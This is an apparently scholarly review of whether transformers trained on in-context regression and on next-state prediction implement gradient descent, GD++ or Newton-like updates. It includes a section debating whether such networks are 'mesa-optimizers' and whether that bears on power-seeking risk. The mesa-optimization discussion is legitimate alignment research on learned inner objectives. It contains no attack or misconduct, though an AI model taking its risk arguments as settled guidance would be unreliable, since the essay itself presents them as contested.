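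A second pass through the layer separates the least-squares loss from the dot-product objective. After the first pass, the context tokens of the example are $(1,\,1.5)$ and $(2,\,3)$. Their labels have become residuals, the part of each original label that the weight 0.5 leaves unexplained. The second pass computes $1.5\cdot1+3\cdot2=7.5$, multiplies by $\eta/N=0.05$ and so in effect adds 0.375 to the weight. The total is 0.875, as in the least-squares column. To take a dot-product step, the layer would need the original labels 2 and 4, from which it would get another 0.5. (From the second pass on, the sum must leave out the query's own token, because its label slot is no longer empty.)

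The deciding factor is therefore how the layer changes the context tokens. A layer that updated only the query's token would make exactly the same first prediction, but if it were applied repeatedly, its predictions would match the dot-product column.

When von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, with each update damped to three quarters of its length, the loss fell steadily. Dot-product steps could not have produced this result. On their data, one full step recovers about half of the hidden vector on average, so 50 damped steps without any subtraction would make the predictions roughly nineteen times too large.

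The test shows that the trained weights perform a least-squares step whenever the layer receives its own output as input, but the one-layer network applies the layer only once. The base objective scores only the query's prediction, and the query's label slot is zero, so the column of $W_Q$ that multiplies labels never receives a gradient and stays near its small starting value. That column influences how the context tokens change. Because it stays small and the layer applies the same matrices to every token, the layer turns the context labels into residuals when it updates the query. Training for a single pass did not select for these residuals. A network with several layers differs because its later layers receive the output of the earlier ones.

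Whether linear attention fits a squared-error objective also depends on whether the layer is taken to read its context all at once or in order. Von Oswald and colleagues take all examples at once and evaluate every error at the starting weight. Behrouz and colleagues process them in order, as a recurrent network would, and list linear attention under the dot-product objective, because each new example adds its product of value and key regardless of what the memory already predicts. In the example, the two objectives give different results from the second pair on. With a step of 0.05 per pair, gradient descent on squared error moves the weight to 0.1 and then, having predicted 0.2 for a label of 4, to 0.48. Plain addition gives 0.1 and then 0.5, which is what the attention layer computes. One pass of linear attention therefore fits either objective when treated as a single batch step, but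 only the dot-product objective when treated as a sequence of updates.

### Preconditioning or a change of coordinates

Even if we settle on least squares, the preconditioner leaves some freedom. Write $\Gamma^{-1}=BB^\top$ and $w=Bu$. Since $w^\top x=u^\top(B^\top x)$, the regression problem in $u$ is the old one with transformed inputs $B^\top x$. A plain gradient step on $u$, translated back, is

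$$w' = w-\eta\, BB^\top\nabla L(w) = w-\eta\,\Gamma^{-1}\nabla L(w).$$

A preconditioned step on the original inputs is therefore the same computation as a plain step on transformed inputs. With ten examples and input variances of 4 and 1, the equivalent change of coordinates multiplies the inputs by about 0.45 and 0.79, which changes their standard deviations from 2 and 1 to about 0.90 and 0.79. One could call the network a clever optimizer, or a simple optimizer that works on normalized data.

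The choice of coordinates doesn't matter when the context has a unique least-squares solution, because that solution is the same in all coordinates. With fewer examples than dimensions, gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest vector that fits the labels, and which vector is shortest depends on whether length is measured in $w$ or in $u$. A ridge penalty also depends on the coordinates, so a claim that a network has a ridge objective needs to specify the coordinates in which the penalty is proportional to squared length.

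### The claim that mesa-optimizers are real in practice

The other doubt concerns the word "optimizer". The Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* summarized the December 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues for readers interested in AI safety. In the discussion, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

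The claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer rests on three premises. The first is that training, not a programmer, produced the algorithm, which the experiments and convergence proofs support well. The second is that the network performs gradient descent on an objective at inference time. This is true under the least-squares reading but, for one layer, equally true under other readings. The third is that performing such a step is enough to make the network an optimizer, and the commenters disagreed about this.

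One of them granted that the network runs an optimization process but thought this mattered little, because the reasons to worry about optimizers, such as a tendency to seek power, depend on an objective that evaluates real-world consequences, and a squared error on a few example pairs does not. The reply was that the 2019 definition requires a search guided by an explicit objective and does not mention power or consequences. If it required either, the training process itself would not count as an optimizer, since it only lowers a loss.

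The reply is right about the definition, but the objection still matters as a claim about risk. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". They also assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, and they say this assumption needs further study. The person who replied conceded that the regression networks are not direct evidence for power-seeking agents. This leaves davidad's narrower claim that training can produce a process of the right formal kind, which was less obvious in 2022 than it is now.

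### A gradient that cannot be pointed elsewhere

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputed the formal claim. The regression transformer implements "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed operation and cannot be given a different loss, unlike a program that accepts an arbitrary function and follows its gradient. The definition requires an explicitly represented objective, which nostalgebraist could not find in the network. Nostalgebraist found it "vacuous" to call such a network an optimizer because, without a requirement that the objective be exchangeable, any program would qualify, since one can always name a function that the program's behavior maximizes.

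In the worked example, the layer never computes the loss. A short script that fits a line using a hand-derived gradient doesn't compute its loss either, yet most people would call what it does optimization, so requiring a computed loss seems too strict a test for whether the network contains an objective. I am less ready to excuse the lack of search. The layer starts from one candidate, moves once and makes no comparisons, so it is closer to a script that doesn't loop than to one that does.

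The charge that the network cannot be redirected is mostly correct. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the labels, and so chooses the vector that the layer moves towards. Labels can even imitate another loss for one step. If the labels 2 and 4 are replaced by their signs, the layer moves the weight to 0.15, exactly as the first step on the mean absolute error would. But the person who edits the prompt is doing the redirecting, and the imitation fails on the second pass, where the layer adds 0.1125 and a step on the absolute error would add another 0.15. The form of the loss is fixed inside the network. Nostalgebraist allowed that one could probably build a similar layer for absolute error, but it would again contain a single gradient.

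The argument from vacuity is weaker as a general point. The 2019 definition considers only internal structure, so it already rules out functions that merely fit a program's behaviour, and exchangeable objectives are not the only way to avoid vacuity. For a single layer, though, the internal structure does little to identify the objective. The same intermediate numbers are consistent with a step on least squares, a step on the dot-product objective and the exact minimum of the quadratic with $\Gamma$. The last is close to what nostalgebraist had in mind, a function that someone constructs afterwards to make the output optimal.

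Nostalgebraist also argued that if larger models determine from the prompt what to optimize, a layer with a fixed loss can't explain how they learn in context. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* makes the same point by asking how GPT would determine a loss from a natural-language prompt.

### Networks that choose among losses

The summary post considers it sensible to define an optimizer as a search process that can be retargeted, but asks where the boundary lies. It asks whether a transformer would qualify if some prompts made it descend the squared error and others the absolute or maximum error, and whether it would qualify if the switch were a parameter inside the network. It also asks how much of a circuit can change before it becomes a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target. The post suggests that there might be no clear cutoff.

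In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) constructed networks much like the ones in these questions. Their attention layers use a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, in place of the softmax. They proved that $L+1$ such layers can approximate $L$ gradient steps on a broad class of convex losses, as long as a sum of ReLUs can approximate the derivative of the loss. Ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, their bound on the number of heads needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each loss requires its own weights, as nostalgebraist expected.

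They then combined several algorithms in one network. In one construction, an attention layer with six heads checks whether the labels in the context are all 0 or 1. If they are, the network approximates logistic regression; if the labels vary continuously, it approximates least squares with high probability. The prompt therefore selects the loss without explicit instruction. This answers the author's hypothetical case, but it probably wouldn't satisfy nostalgebraist, because the network contains two fixed gradients and a switch between them, and a prompt can't add a third gradient.

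Another construction splits the context in two. The network runs several ridge regressions with different penalties on one part, computes the error of each on the other part, and outputs a combination of those whose error is close to the lowest. This fits the 2019 definition better than a gradient step does, because the network explicitly scores a set of candidates and selects among them by score. The scoring rule is still fixed. Bai and colleagues also chose the weights by hand, so the construction proves that a transformer can contain such a search, not that training produces one.

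They did train a network on a related problem, in which the label noise in each regression task had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best ridge penalty for the noisier tasks is 25 times the best penalty for the less noisy ones. With 20 examples in the context, the network came close to the lowest achievable error on both kinds of task and did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Networks trained at only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

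The trained network clearly adapts its predictions to the noise, but it doesn't have to score candidates on held-out examples to do this. The optimal predictor for this mixture is an average of the two ridge solutions, with weights that depend on the context, and a network could approximate that average directly. Both methods can reach nearly the same error, so comparing errors can't establish which one the network learned.

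## Deeper networks and the optimizers they learn

One gradient step leaves much of a regression problem unsolved. Stacking $K$ copies of the constructed attention layer gives $K$ steps, because each layer passes its residuals to the next. But the multi-layer networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained generally did better than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent with a tuned learning rate. Their predictions still approached the least-squares solution, but by a faster method.

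### Gradient steps on reshaped inputs

The simplest deep network applies one layer twice with the same weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent, which they named GD++, describes it well. In GD++, each layer updates the labels as before and also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma X^\top X)\,x_j .$$

(The product is $XX^\top$ because the inputs are the columns of $X$.) This takes two additions to the constructed weights: an identity block in the value matrix, so that the values include the inputs, and a block $-\gamma I$ in the projection matrix.

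The change helps because the least-squares loss is steeper in some directions than in others. Its curvature along each eigenvector of $X^\top X$ is proportional to the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The learning rate must be small enough for the steepest direction, which slows progress in the flattest one. The number of steps therefore grows with the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. GD++ turns each $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, eigenvalues of 3 and 1 become 1.47 and 0.81, and the condition number falls from 3 to about 1.8.

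The minimum stays where it was. Let $H=I-\gamma X^\top X$ and let $r_i$ be the residuals after the first step. The second layer adds to the query's prediction

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i\,(Hx_i)^\top(Hx_q) = \left(\frac{\eta}{N}\,H^2\sum_i r_i x_i\right)^{\!\top} x_q ,$$

which is a step on the original least-squares loss with the preconditioner $H^2$. As long as $H$ is invertible, this step vanishes only where the gradient does. A single layer has to use one fixed preconditioner for all prompts, whereas $H^2$ depends on the inputs in the context.

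The value of $\gamma$ is still fixed in the weights. In the trained two-layer networks it was 0.179 for contexts of 10 examples and 0.029 for contexts of 100, because $X^\top X$ grows with the number of examples. A larger $\gamma$ would be harmful because eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ near $1/\gamma$ collapse towards zero and those above $2/\gamma$ grow. The formula therefore predicts the same problem on inputs much larger than those in training.

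### Ten tuned numbers

GD++ has two free parameters for the looped two-layer network, $\eta$ and $\gamma$. With both tuned, it matched the trained network's loss and predictions, including on unfamiliar input distributions. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones also worked, after the same scale correction as in the one-layer case.

A network of five layers with separate weights needed its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. GD++ then matched it almost perfectly on training-like prompts, but averaging the weights raised the loss for most random seeds. A change of scale in one layer can be offset in another, and the simple correction misses this. The match also loosened far from the training range. (To keep training stable, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token values in these deeper networks to between −10 and 10, which also limits how badly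 either method can fail.)

Ten adjustable numbers make a good fit less surprising. But von Oswald and colleagues tuned them to lower the regression loss, as they did the network's roughly 2,400 weights, rather than to imitate the network's predictions. A more serious weakness is that the network and the tuned algorithm both had losses close to zero. Any two accurate solvers make nearly the same predictions on ordinary prompts, whatever their algorithms, so unusual inputs are the more informative test for the five-layer network, and the agreement was weaker on those.

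Theory gives a better reply, because it arrives at GD++ without a fit. Ahn and colleagues analysed linear attention networks of any depth, with inputs from $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ and hidden vectors from $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$. They gave layer $\ell$ a matrix $A_\ell$ for comparing inputs and a matrix $B_\ell$ for transforming them, and kept most other weights at zero. They proved that the settings

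$$A_\ell = a_\ell\,\Sigma^{-1},\qquad B_\ell = b_\ell\, I$$

include points at which the gradient of the base objective is as close to zero as one likes. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, this family is GD++.

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum, and Ahn and colleagues showed that the base objective can have several critical points. Their experiments suggest that training finds this critical point. They trained three layers on five-dimensional problems from random starting matrices, and the loss approached zero. The diagonal entries of $B$ were about 0.90 in the first layer and 0.56 in the second, and the off-diagonal entries were no larger than 0.02. However, only the permitted blocks could change, so the experiment doesn't test unrestricted training.

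In a simpler experiment they fixed $B_\ell$ at zero, which leaves preconditioned gradient descent with three steps. With the preconditioner factored out, the step lengths were about 0.69, 0.43 and 1.71. A step of length $a$ multiplies the error in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-a\lambda$, so each step removes the error completely at one curvature, about 1.4, 2.3 and 0.6 respectively. These values span most of the range expected with 20 examples in five dimensions. At a curvature of 2, the first two steps reduce the error to 5% of its initial size and the last raises it to 13%. A method that accepts a candidate objective only if every layer lowers it could therefore reject the least-squares loss on some prompts, even though the network as a whole minimizes it well.

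Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, recovered the same update from trained weights. Their networks fill in a hidden block of a low-rank matrix, and regression is the case where the block is a single number. They pruned the heads in each layer from eight to one with little effect on the error, then rounded the weights. This left nearly diagonal matrices with three scalars per layer. The resulting algorithm reproduced the network's activations at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

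The scalars also followed a rule in which each layer's effective step was a constant divided by the squared norm of the current input matrix. The constant was about 1 for the change to the inputs and 1.9 for the change to the predictions. Two constants and this rule therefore replace a separate pair of numbers for each layer, which largely answers the objection about free parameters. The extracted algorithm behaves slightly better than the network because it computes the norm from each prompt, while the network's scalars are fixed at values that suit the largest norms in a typical training batch.

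### Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deeper transformers do something better than gradient descent. They compared them with an iteration that approximates the inverse of $S=X^\top X/N$:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_k\,\frac{X^\top y}{N}.$$

It is a form of Newton's method, and a second-order method because it corrects for curvature. Each iteration squares the remaining error factor $I-M_kS$. If it starts at $M_0=\eta I$, then $w_0$ is the result of one gradient step, and $w_k$ is exactly the result of $2^k$ gradient steps. For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, with $S=2.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the values of $M$ are 0.1, 0.175 and 0.273, which give weights of 0.5, 0.875 and 1.37. Gradient descent reaches these weights after one, two and four steps. (Fu and colleagues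 start from a multiple of $S$ instead, which changes the path but not the doubling.)

They used the same 12-layer softmax transformer and the same task as Garg and colleagues. To get a prediction from each intermediate layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on that layer's activations. They then found the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to the layer's errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of additional steps. The last few layers added little because the predictions already matched those of least squares.

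One test used badly conditioned data, which slows gradient descent. Half of the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, and the eigenvectors were drawn anew for every prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the ordinary data, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations. The construction uses ReLU attention without the trained network's causal mask, and it performs one iteration per layer where the trained network seemed to perform three. It therefore can't be the algorithm the trained network learned, and they don't claim it is. BFGS, another method that uses curvature information, also matched the layers linearly, and they conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order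 method. The evidence is behavioural, and the readouts they trained for each layer may have contributed to the match. But it is hard to see how a linear readout could produce such a regular gain in speed from a network that takes one plain gradient step per layer.

The dispute over whether transformers learn gradient descent or Newton's method was partly about terminology. In 2024, Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ is a second-order method if its parameters are well chosen. Like Newton's method, it then reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ in on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. Their proof sets $\gamma$ in each layer to $1/(3\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest current eigenvalue. A condition number of 100 then falls in successive layers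 to about 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003, at which point a single gradient step nearly solves the problem. The two accounts therefore agree for linear attention, but no comparable analysis of the softmax network's weights supports the behavioural match.

### Labels with varying noise

The best ridge penalty depends on how noisy the labels are. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear attention networks of one to seven layers on tasks with 10 dimensions and 20 examples, and drew a new noise level for every prompt. Networks restricted to the GD++ form predicted much like ridge regression with one penalty for all prompts, and additional layers soon stopped helping. Unrestricted networks did far better. When the noise level ranged from zero to a maximum of 4 or more, four layers were enough to beat a ridge regression that estimates the noise from the residuals of a least-squares fit.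 Networks with five or more layers matched or beat a version of that estimator tuned to the task.

Networks with only diagonal weight matrices performed about as well in most cases, which let Vladymyrov and colleagues take the algorithm apart. GD++ lacks two of its terms. One rescales the labels by a factor that depends on their total size, so that large labels, which suggest more noise, shrink towards zero. The other adds a multiple of the labels to the inputs. After some simplification, its effect is to multiply the next gradient step by

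$$1+\omega\sum_i \rho_i^2 ,$$

where $\rho_i$ are the residuals of the least-squares fit and $\omega$ is a learned number. If $\omega$ is negative, noisier prompts get shorter steps. Shorter steps leave the weight vector closer to zero, as a larger ridge penalty would.

This makes it harder to say what the inner objective is. The network's predictions come close to those of ridge regression with the right penalty, yet no penalty appears in its computation. The network can be described as minimizing a ridge objective whose penalty it estimates, or as minimizing the least-squares loss but stopping early when the data look noisy. The second description is closer to what the weights compute. Either description must also account for noise levels absent from training, where the networks differed. After training on noise levels of 1 and 3 only, the unrestricted seven-layer network had the lower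 error at those levels, but the diagonal one did better at other levels.

### Solutions without descent

The exact solution requires division, but linear attention can only multiply and add. Standard transformers can divide using layer normalization, which divides a token's entries by their standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues had already used layer normalization in a construction in 2022.

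*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs a two-layer network on this principle for problems with a single input variable and an intercept. The least-squares slope is then $C/V$, the covariance of inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. The first layer subtracts the means. The second computes $C$ and $V$ and produces an output for which the standard deviation in the normalization is proportional to $V$.

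To find out whether training produces this solution, Hagiwara trained ten such networks to output the least-squares prediction and checked whether the second layer's normalization divided by $V$. The correlation between the two reciprocals exceeded 0.9 in only two runs. In the most accurate run it was 0.51, so that network probably used another mechanism.

A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), excludes the query from the sums. Again two runs in ten passed 0.9, but this time one of them was the most accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent on the slope, with the means already subtracted and the best learning rate, have an error of 0.000061, so the errors alone would not distinguish that run from gradient descent. Hagiwara argues against descent on the grounds that two layers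 are too few for four steps, since a construction for two steps took three layers. This rules out the known construction, but perhaps not every possible one.

A network that computes $C/V$ minimizes the least-squares loss exactly, but it does no search, since it never evaluates a candidate or follows a gradient. It is therefore not an optimizer under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, even though it fits the objective better than any network that takes a few gradient steps. These are small networks trained on an unusual target, the least-squares prediction itself, and both papers describe a minority of runs. Still, they show that a network can agree closely with least squares without being a mesa-optimizer.

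### Regression on learned features

All these networks fit linear functions. Full transformers also contain MLPs, small feed-forward networks that process each token separately. If an MLP turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, a linear attention layer after it can take a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\left(w^\top m(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 .$$

The model is still linear in $w$, but its predictions can be curved functions of $x$.

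Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves. Each task had a random amplitude between 0.1 and 5, a random phase, and ten points with inputs between −5 and 5. The network mapped each token to 40 dimensions, passed it through an MLP with 160 hidden units and then applied one linear attention layer. They also trained a second network from the same initial MLP weights, with an explicit gradient step in place of the learned attention layer. The two networks produced almost the same curves both before and after the step, and their losses matched.

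The inner objective has the same form as in the linear case, but its formula must now include the learned features. The MLP processes input and label together, so the attention layer fits a transformed label that can depend on both. An objective-recovery method that returned "squared error" for this network would have identified the form of the loss but not the features or transformed labels it uses. With a single attention layer, least squares and the dot-product objective are as hard to tell apart as they were for linear functions.

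### Recovering the algorithm and recovering the objective

Suppose a method identified the least-squares loss as the objective of three networks, one using plain gradient descent, one using GD++ and one computing $C/V$. It would be right about the target all three share, but the networks behave differently on unusual prompts. If the inputs become ten times larger, the exact formula still works, while GD++ with a fixed $\gamma$ diverges. The base objective may not favour the more robust algorithm. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that estimates the hidden vector by applying its layer repeatedly. Training with more repetitions moved it towards a general gradient descent solver and improved its results off-distribution, even when the loss on the training distribution stayed at zero.

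Knowing the algorithm also isn't always enough to identify the objective. In the construction by Fu and colleagues, the layers that carry out Newton's method use only the inputs, and the labels aren't used until the final layers. Fully decoding the middle layers would therefore show only that they invert a matrix. If the final layers multiply the inverse by $X^\top y$, the network solves least squares for the given labels, but the same middle layers would work in a network that fits only the labels' signs. GD++ also transforms the inputs without using the labels.

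Lutz and colleagues go further and object to reading GD++ as gradient descent on any function of $w$, because their networks map data to data and nothing in training refers to a weight vector. They prefer to describe the computation as direct prediction inside a loop that improves the conditioning of the inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that at every layer of a linear attention network, the query's prediction equals $w_\ell^\top x_q$ for some vector $w_\ell$ that depends on the context. This holds for any network weights, including random ones, so the existence of $w_\ell$ does not answer the objection. The case for an optimizer has to rest on how $w_\ell$ changes from layer to layer.

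## Transformers trained to predict the next state of a dynamical system

The networks described so far learned regression because researchers trained them on regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained theirs only to predict the next element of a sequence, the basic training task of language models. No sequence contained labelled examples, yet the trained networks fitted a linear model to each new sequence by something close to least squares. They could also apply this procedure to regression prompts, but imperfectly, in a way that follows from their inner objective.

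### Three kinds of sequence and one inner objective

The sequences come from simulated dynamical systems, in which a rule turns each state into the next:

$$h_{t+1} = W_* f(h_t) + \varepsilon_t,\qquad s_t = C_* h_t + \delta_t .$$

Here $h_t$ is the state, $s_t$ is the network's observation at step $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\delta_t$ are Gaussian noise. For every sequence, von Oswald and colleagues drew a new random orthogonal matrix $W_*$, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. In the linear systems, $f$ is the identity and the network receives the whole state. In the partly observed systems, a random matrix $C_*$ maps the 15-dimensional state to a 5-dimensional observation. In the nonlinear systems, $f$ is a small neural network and the transformer again receives the whole state.

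The base objective is the squared error of the predicted next observation, summed over all positions in the sequence. Because the rule changes with every sequence, the network has to estimate $W_*$ from the states it has already received. For the linear systems, the proposed inner objective at step $t$ is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12 \left\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\rVert^2 ,$$

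the summed squared error of a linear next-state model $\Phi$ over the context so far. The entries of $\Phi$ are fast weights, which exist only in the network's activations and change as the sequence unfolds. Each row of $\Phi$ is a regression of its own, with the current state as input and one coordinate of the next state as label. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) uses the same decomposition.

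Suppose the hidden rule is a quarter turn in the plane, and the context is $s_1=(1,0)$, $s_2=(0,1)$, $s_3=(-1,0)$. It contains two pairs, $s_1\to s_2$ and $s_2\to s_3$. One gradient step from $\Phi=0$ gives the prediction

$$\eta\left[s_2\,(s_1^\top s_3) + s_3\,(s_2^\top s_3)\right] = \eta\left[-1\cdot(0,1) + 0\cdot(-1,0)\right] = \eta\,(0,-1).$$

The true next state is $(0,-1)$, so a learning rate of 1 gives the exact answer.

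The other two kinds of system use the same loss but need different inputs. One observation of a partly observed system isn't enough to determine the next, but several stacked together can be. Without noise, and barring degenerate cases, a linear map takes each stack to the next if the stack has at least as many entries as the hidden state. Here that requires three observations of five entries each. For the nonlinear systems, the regression runs on features of the state, which the network's MLPs can compute.

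### Token binding

A linear attention layer can take a gradient step on $L_t$ only if each token contains a state and its successor. The construction in the 2023 study uses the tokens $(\Phi_0 s_t,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1})$, where $\Phi_0$ is the starting guess. The key comes from the earlier state $s_{t-1}$, the value from the prediction error on $s_t$, and the query from the current state. But an ordinary transformer receives one state per token, so it has to assemble the pairs itself.

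In their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues had already studied this problem with regression prompts. They put inputs and labels into alternating tokens and trained a network with two attention layers. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, which suggested that the first layer was doing something other than gradient descent. They found that shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token but not to the others. They interpret this as copying, in which the first layer merges each input with its label and the second takes the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as when each token already contained an input and its label. It also worked only with a softmax in the first layer, although they had proved that suitable weights exist for linear attention too.

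The next-state predictors develop the same mechanism, known as token binding. In a seven-layer softmax transformer trained on linear systems, a linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered state 49 almost perfectly, and its error rose quickly for earlier states. This matches the attention pattern, in which the first layer attends to the current and previous positions regardless of the data. On partly observed systems, the probes recovered the current observation and the four before it. Three observations suffice without noise, but more are useful when there is noise. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) also reports that attention builds an implicit state from delayed observations when measurements are incomplete.

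Token binding determines which pairs appear in the sum $L_t$, so it is effectively part of the inner objective.

### Descent and preconditioning in the later layers

Further gradient steps are harder here than on regression prompts because a next-state predictor has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. After one gradient layer, the token at position 10 contains the residual of a model fitted to the first 10 states, and the token at position 40 contains the residual of a model fitted to the first 40. A second gradient layer would add up residuals from many different models. Von Oswald and colleagues call the resulting algorithm biased and expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent. *Test-Time Forecasting* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when attention covers the whole trajectory, repeating one linear attention layer performs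 gradient descent on this loss.

The 2023 study offers a construction that avoids the problem. It adds a ridge penalty $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$ to $L_t$, whose minimizer then predicts

$$\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\, s_{t'}^\top \left(A_t^{-1} s_t\right),\qquad A_t=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I .$$

Without the inverse, this would be the prediction after one gradient step from zero. The early layers can therefore replace the current state $s_t$ with an approximation of $A_t^{-1}s_t$, and a single layer at the end can then compute the prediction with one gradient step. A simple way to approximate $A_t^{-1}s_t$ is to start at $x=s_t$ and repeat $x \leftarrow s_t + (I-A_t)\,x$. In one dimension, with $A_t=0.5$ and $s_t=1$, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the exact value of 2. The iteration converges only if $A_t$ is suitably scaled, and the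 study uses a faster variant, Chebyshev iteration. Each step compares the current $x$ only with the original states, so the mask does not interfere with the iteration.

This construction uses the targets $s_{t'+1}$ only in the last layer. The trained networks appear to improve the prediction and the preconditioning at the same time.

### Evidence from the trained networks

To study the later layers alone, von Oswald and colleagues first gave linear attention networks tokens that already contained pairs of neighbouring states. A single layer trained on these tokens implemented one gradient step almost exactly, as its weights and its loss at each context length showed. The fit was perfect when they allowed a learned starting matrix $\Phi_0$ as well as a learned step size. They attribute faint additional structure in the weights to a modified inner objective, so $L_t$ describes even this simplest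 case very well but not completely.

With six layers, the weights were still highly regular. Two $40\times40$ matrix products, with 3,200 entries in total, determine what each head does. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced them with matrices built from blocks proportional to the identity, which left 16 numbers per head. The compressed network reached the same loss as the trained one, and averaging the two sets of weights barely raised the loss. But the 16-number formula is convoluted, and they could not connect it exactly to their construction or read the network's objective from it.

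They therefore fitted separate linear probes to the activations at each layer and position. One set of probes predicted the next state $s_{t+1}$, and the other predicted the preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}s_t$. Both sets became more accurate with depth and with context length, in the linear attention networks and in full transformers with softmax and MLPs.

The next-state probes are weak evidence, because they would improve with depth in any network that refines its prediction gradually. The preconditioning probes are more specific, since $A_t^{-1}s_t$ is an intermediate result of least squares and has few other obvious uses. In a control experiment, every training sequence had the same matrix $W_*$, so the network could store it. A one-layer network then did far better than one gradient step, and its weights looked less orderly. The preconditioning probes did poorly on a six-layer network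 and barely improved with depth. This strengthens the evidence from those probes, because it shows that they don't succeed on every network that predicts well, but they still can't establish that the later layers use the quantity they find. The control also shows that next-state prediction produces a mesa-optimizer only if the data vary in a way that makes learning in context worthwhile.

The theory assumes linear attention. To test how much the softmax matters, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one layer at a time in trained softmax transformers with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. They varied the state dimension from 4 to 60 and kept the context four times as long as the dimension. In high dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. The first layer could not be linearized, as one would expect if it copies tokens. The approximation was worse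 in low dimensions. Because they replaced only one layer at a time, the experiment doesn't show that a network would still work with all its later layers linearized.

The last comparison is behavioural. As context length increased, the error of a three-layer transformer fell almost exactly as the error of three steps of the constructed algorithm did, and a seven-layer transformer matched seven steps. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm's parameters for accuracy, not for resemblance to the network. The match also held on the partly observed and nonlinear systems, as long as the algorithm received stacked observations or the true features. But the layers can't correspond exactly to the steps, because if the first layer binds tokens, a seven-layer network has only six layers left for seven steps.

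Later work supports the least-squares account, at least for predictions. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a transformer's errors near the start of sequences from held-out linear systems closely matched those of the least-squares predictor. The inner objective is more complicated in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, where each 40-state sequence switches from one linear system to another partway through. A single sum of squared errors over the whole context would mix the two systems. A trained transformer instead came close to a Bayesian average of many ridge regressions, each assuming a different switch time.

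### Retrieval by induction heads

Induction heads offer a rival explanation of in-context learning. An induction head is a circuit of two attention layers that finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and copies what came after them. For continuous states, its prediction is

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\beta\, s_{t'}^\top s_t\right),$$

where a large $\beta$ makes it copy the successor of the single best match. The first layer of this circuit binds neighbouring tokens, just as in the least-squares account. The accounts differ about the later layers.

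Retrieval and the gradient step make different predictions in the quarter-turn example. The current state $(-1,0)$ is the opposite of $s_1$ and perpendicular to $s_2$. With $\beta=1$, retrieval gives the successors of $s_1$ and $s_2$ weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and predicts about $(-0.73,\,0.27)$. With a very large $\beta$, it predicts $(-1,0)$. Neither is close to the true next state, $(0,-1)$. Retrieval can only average states that have already occurred, because softmax weights are never negative. The gradient step predicts the correct state by giving $s_2$ a weight of $-1$.

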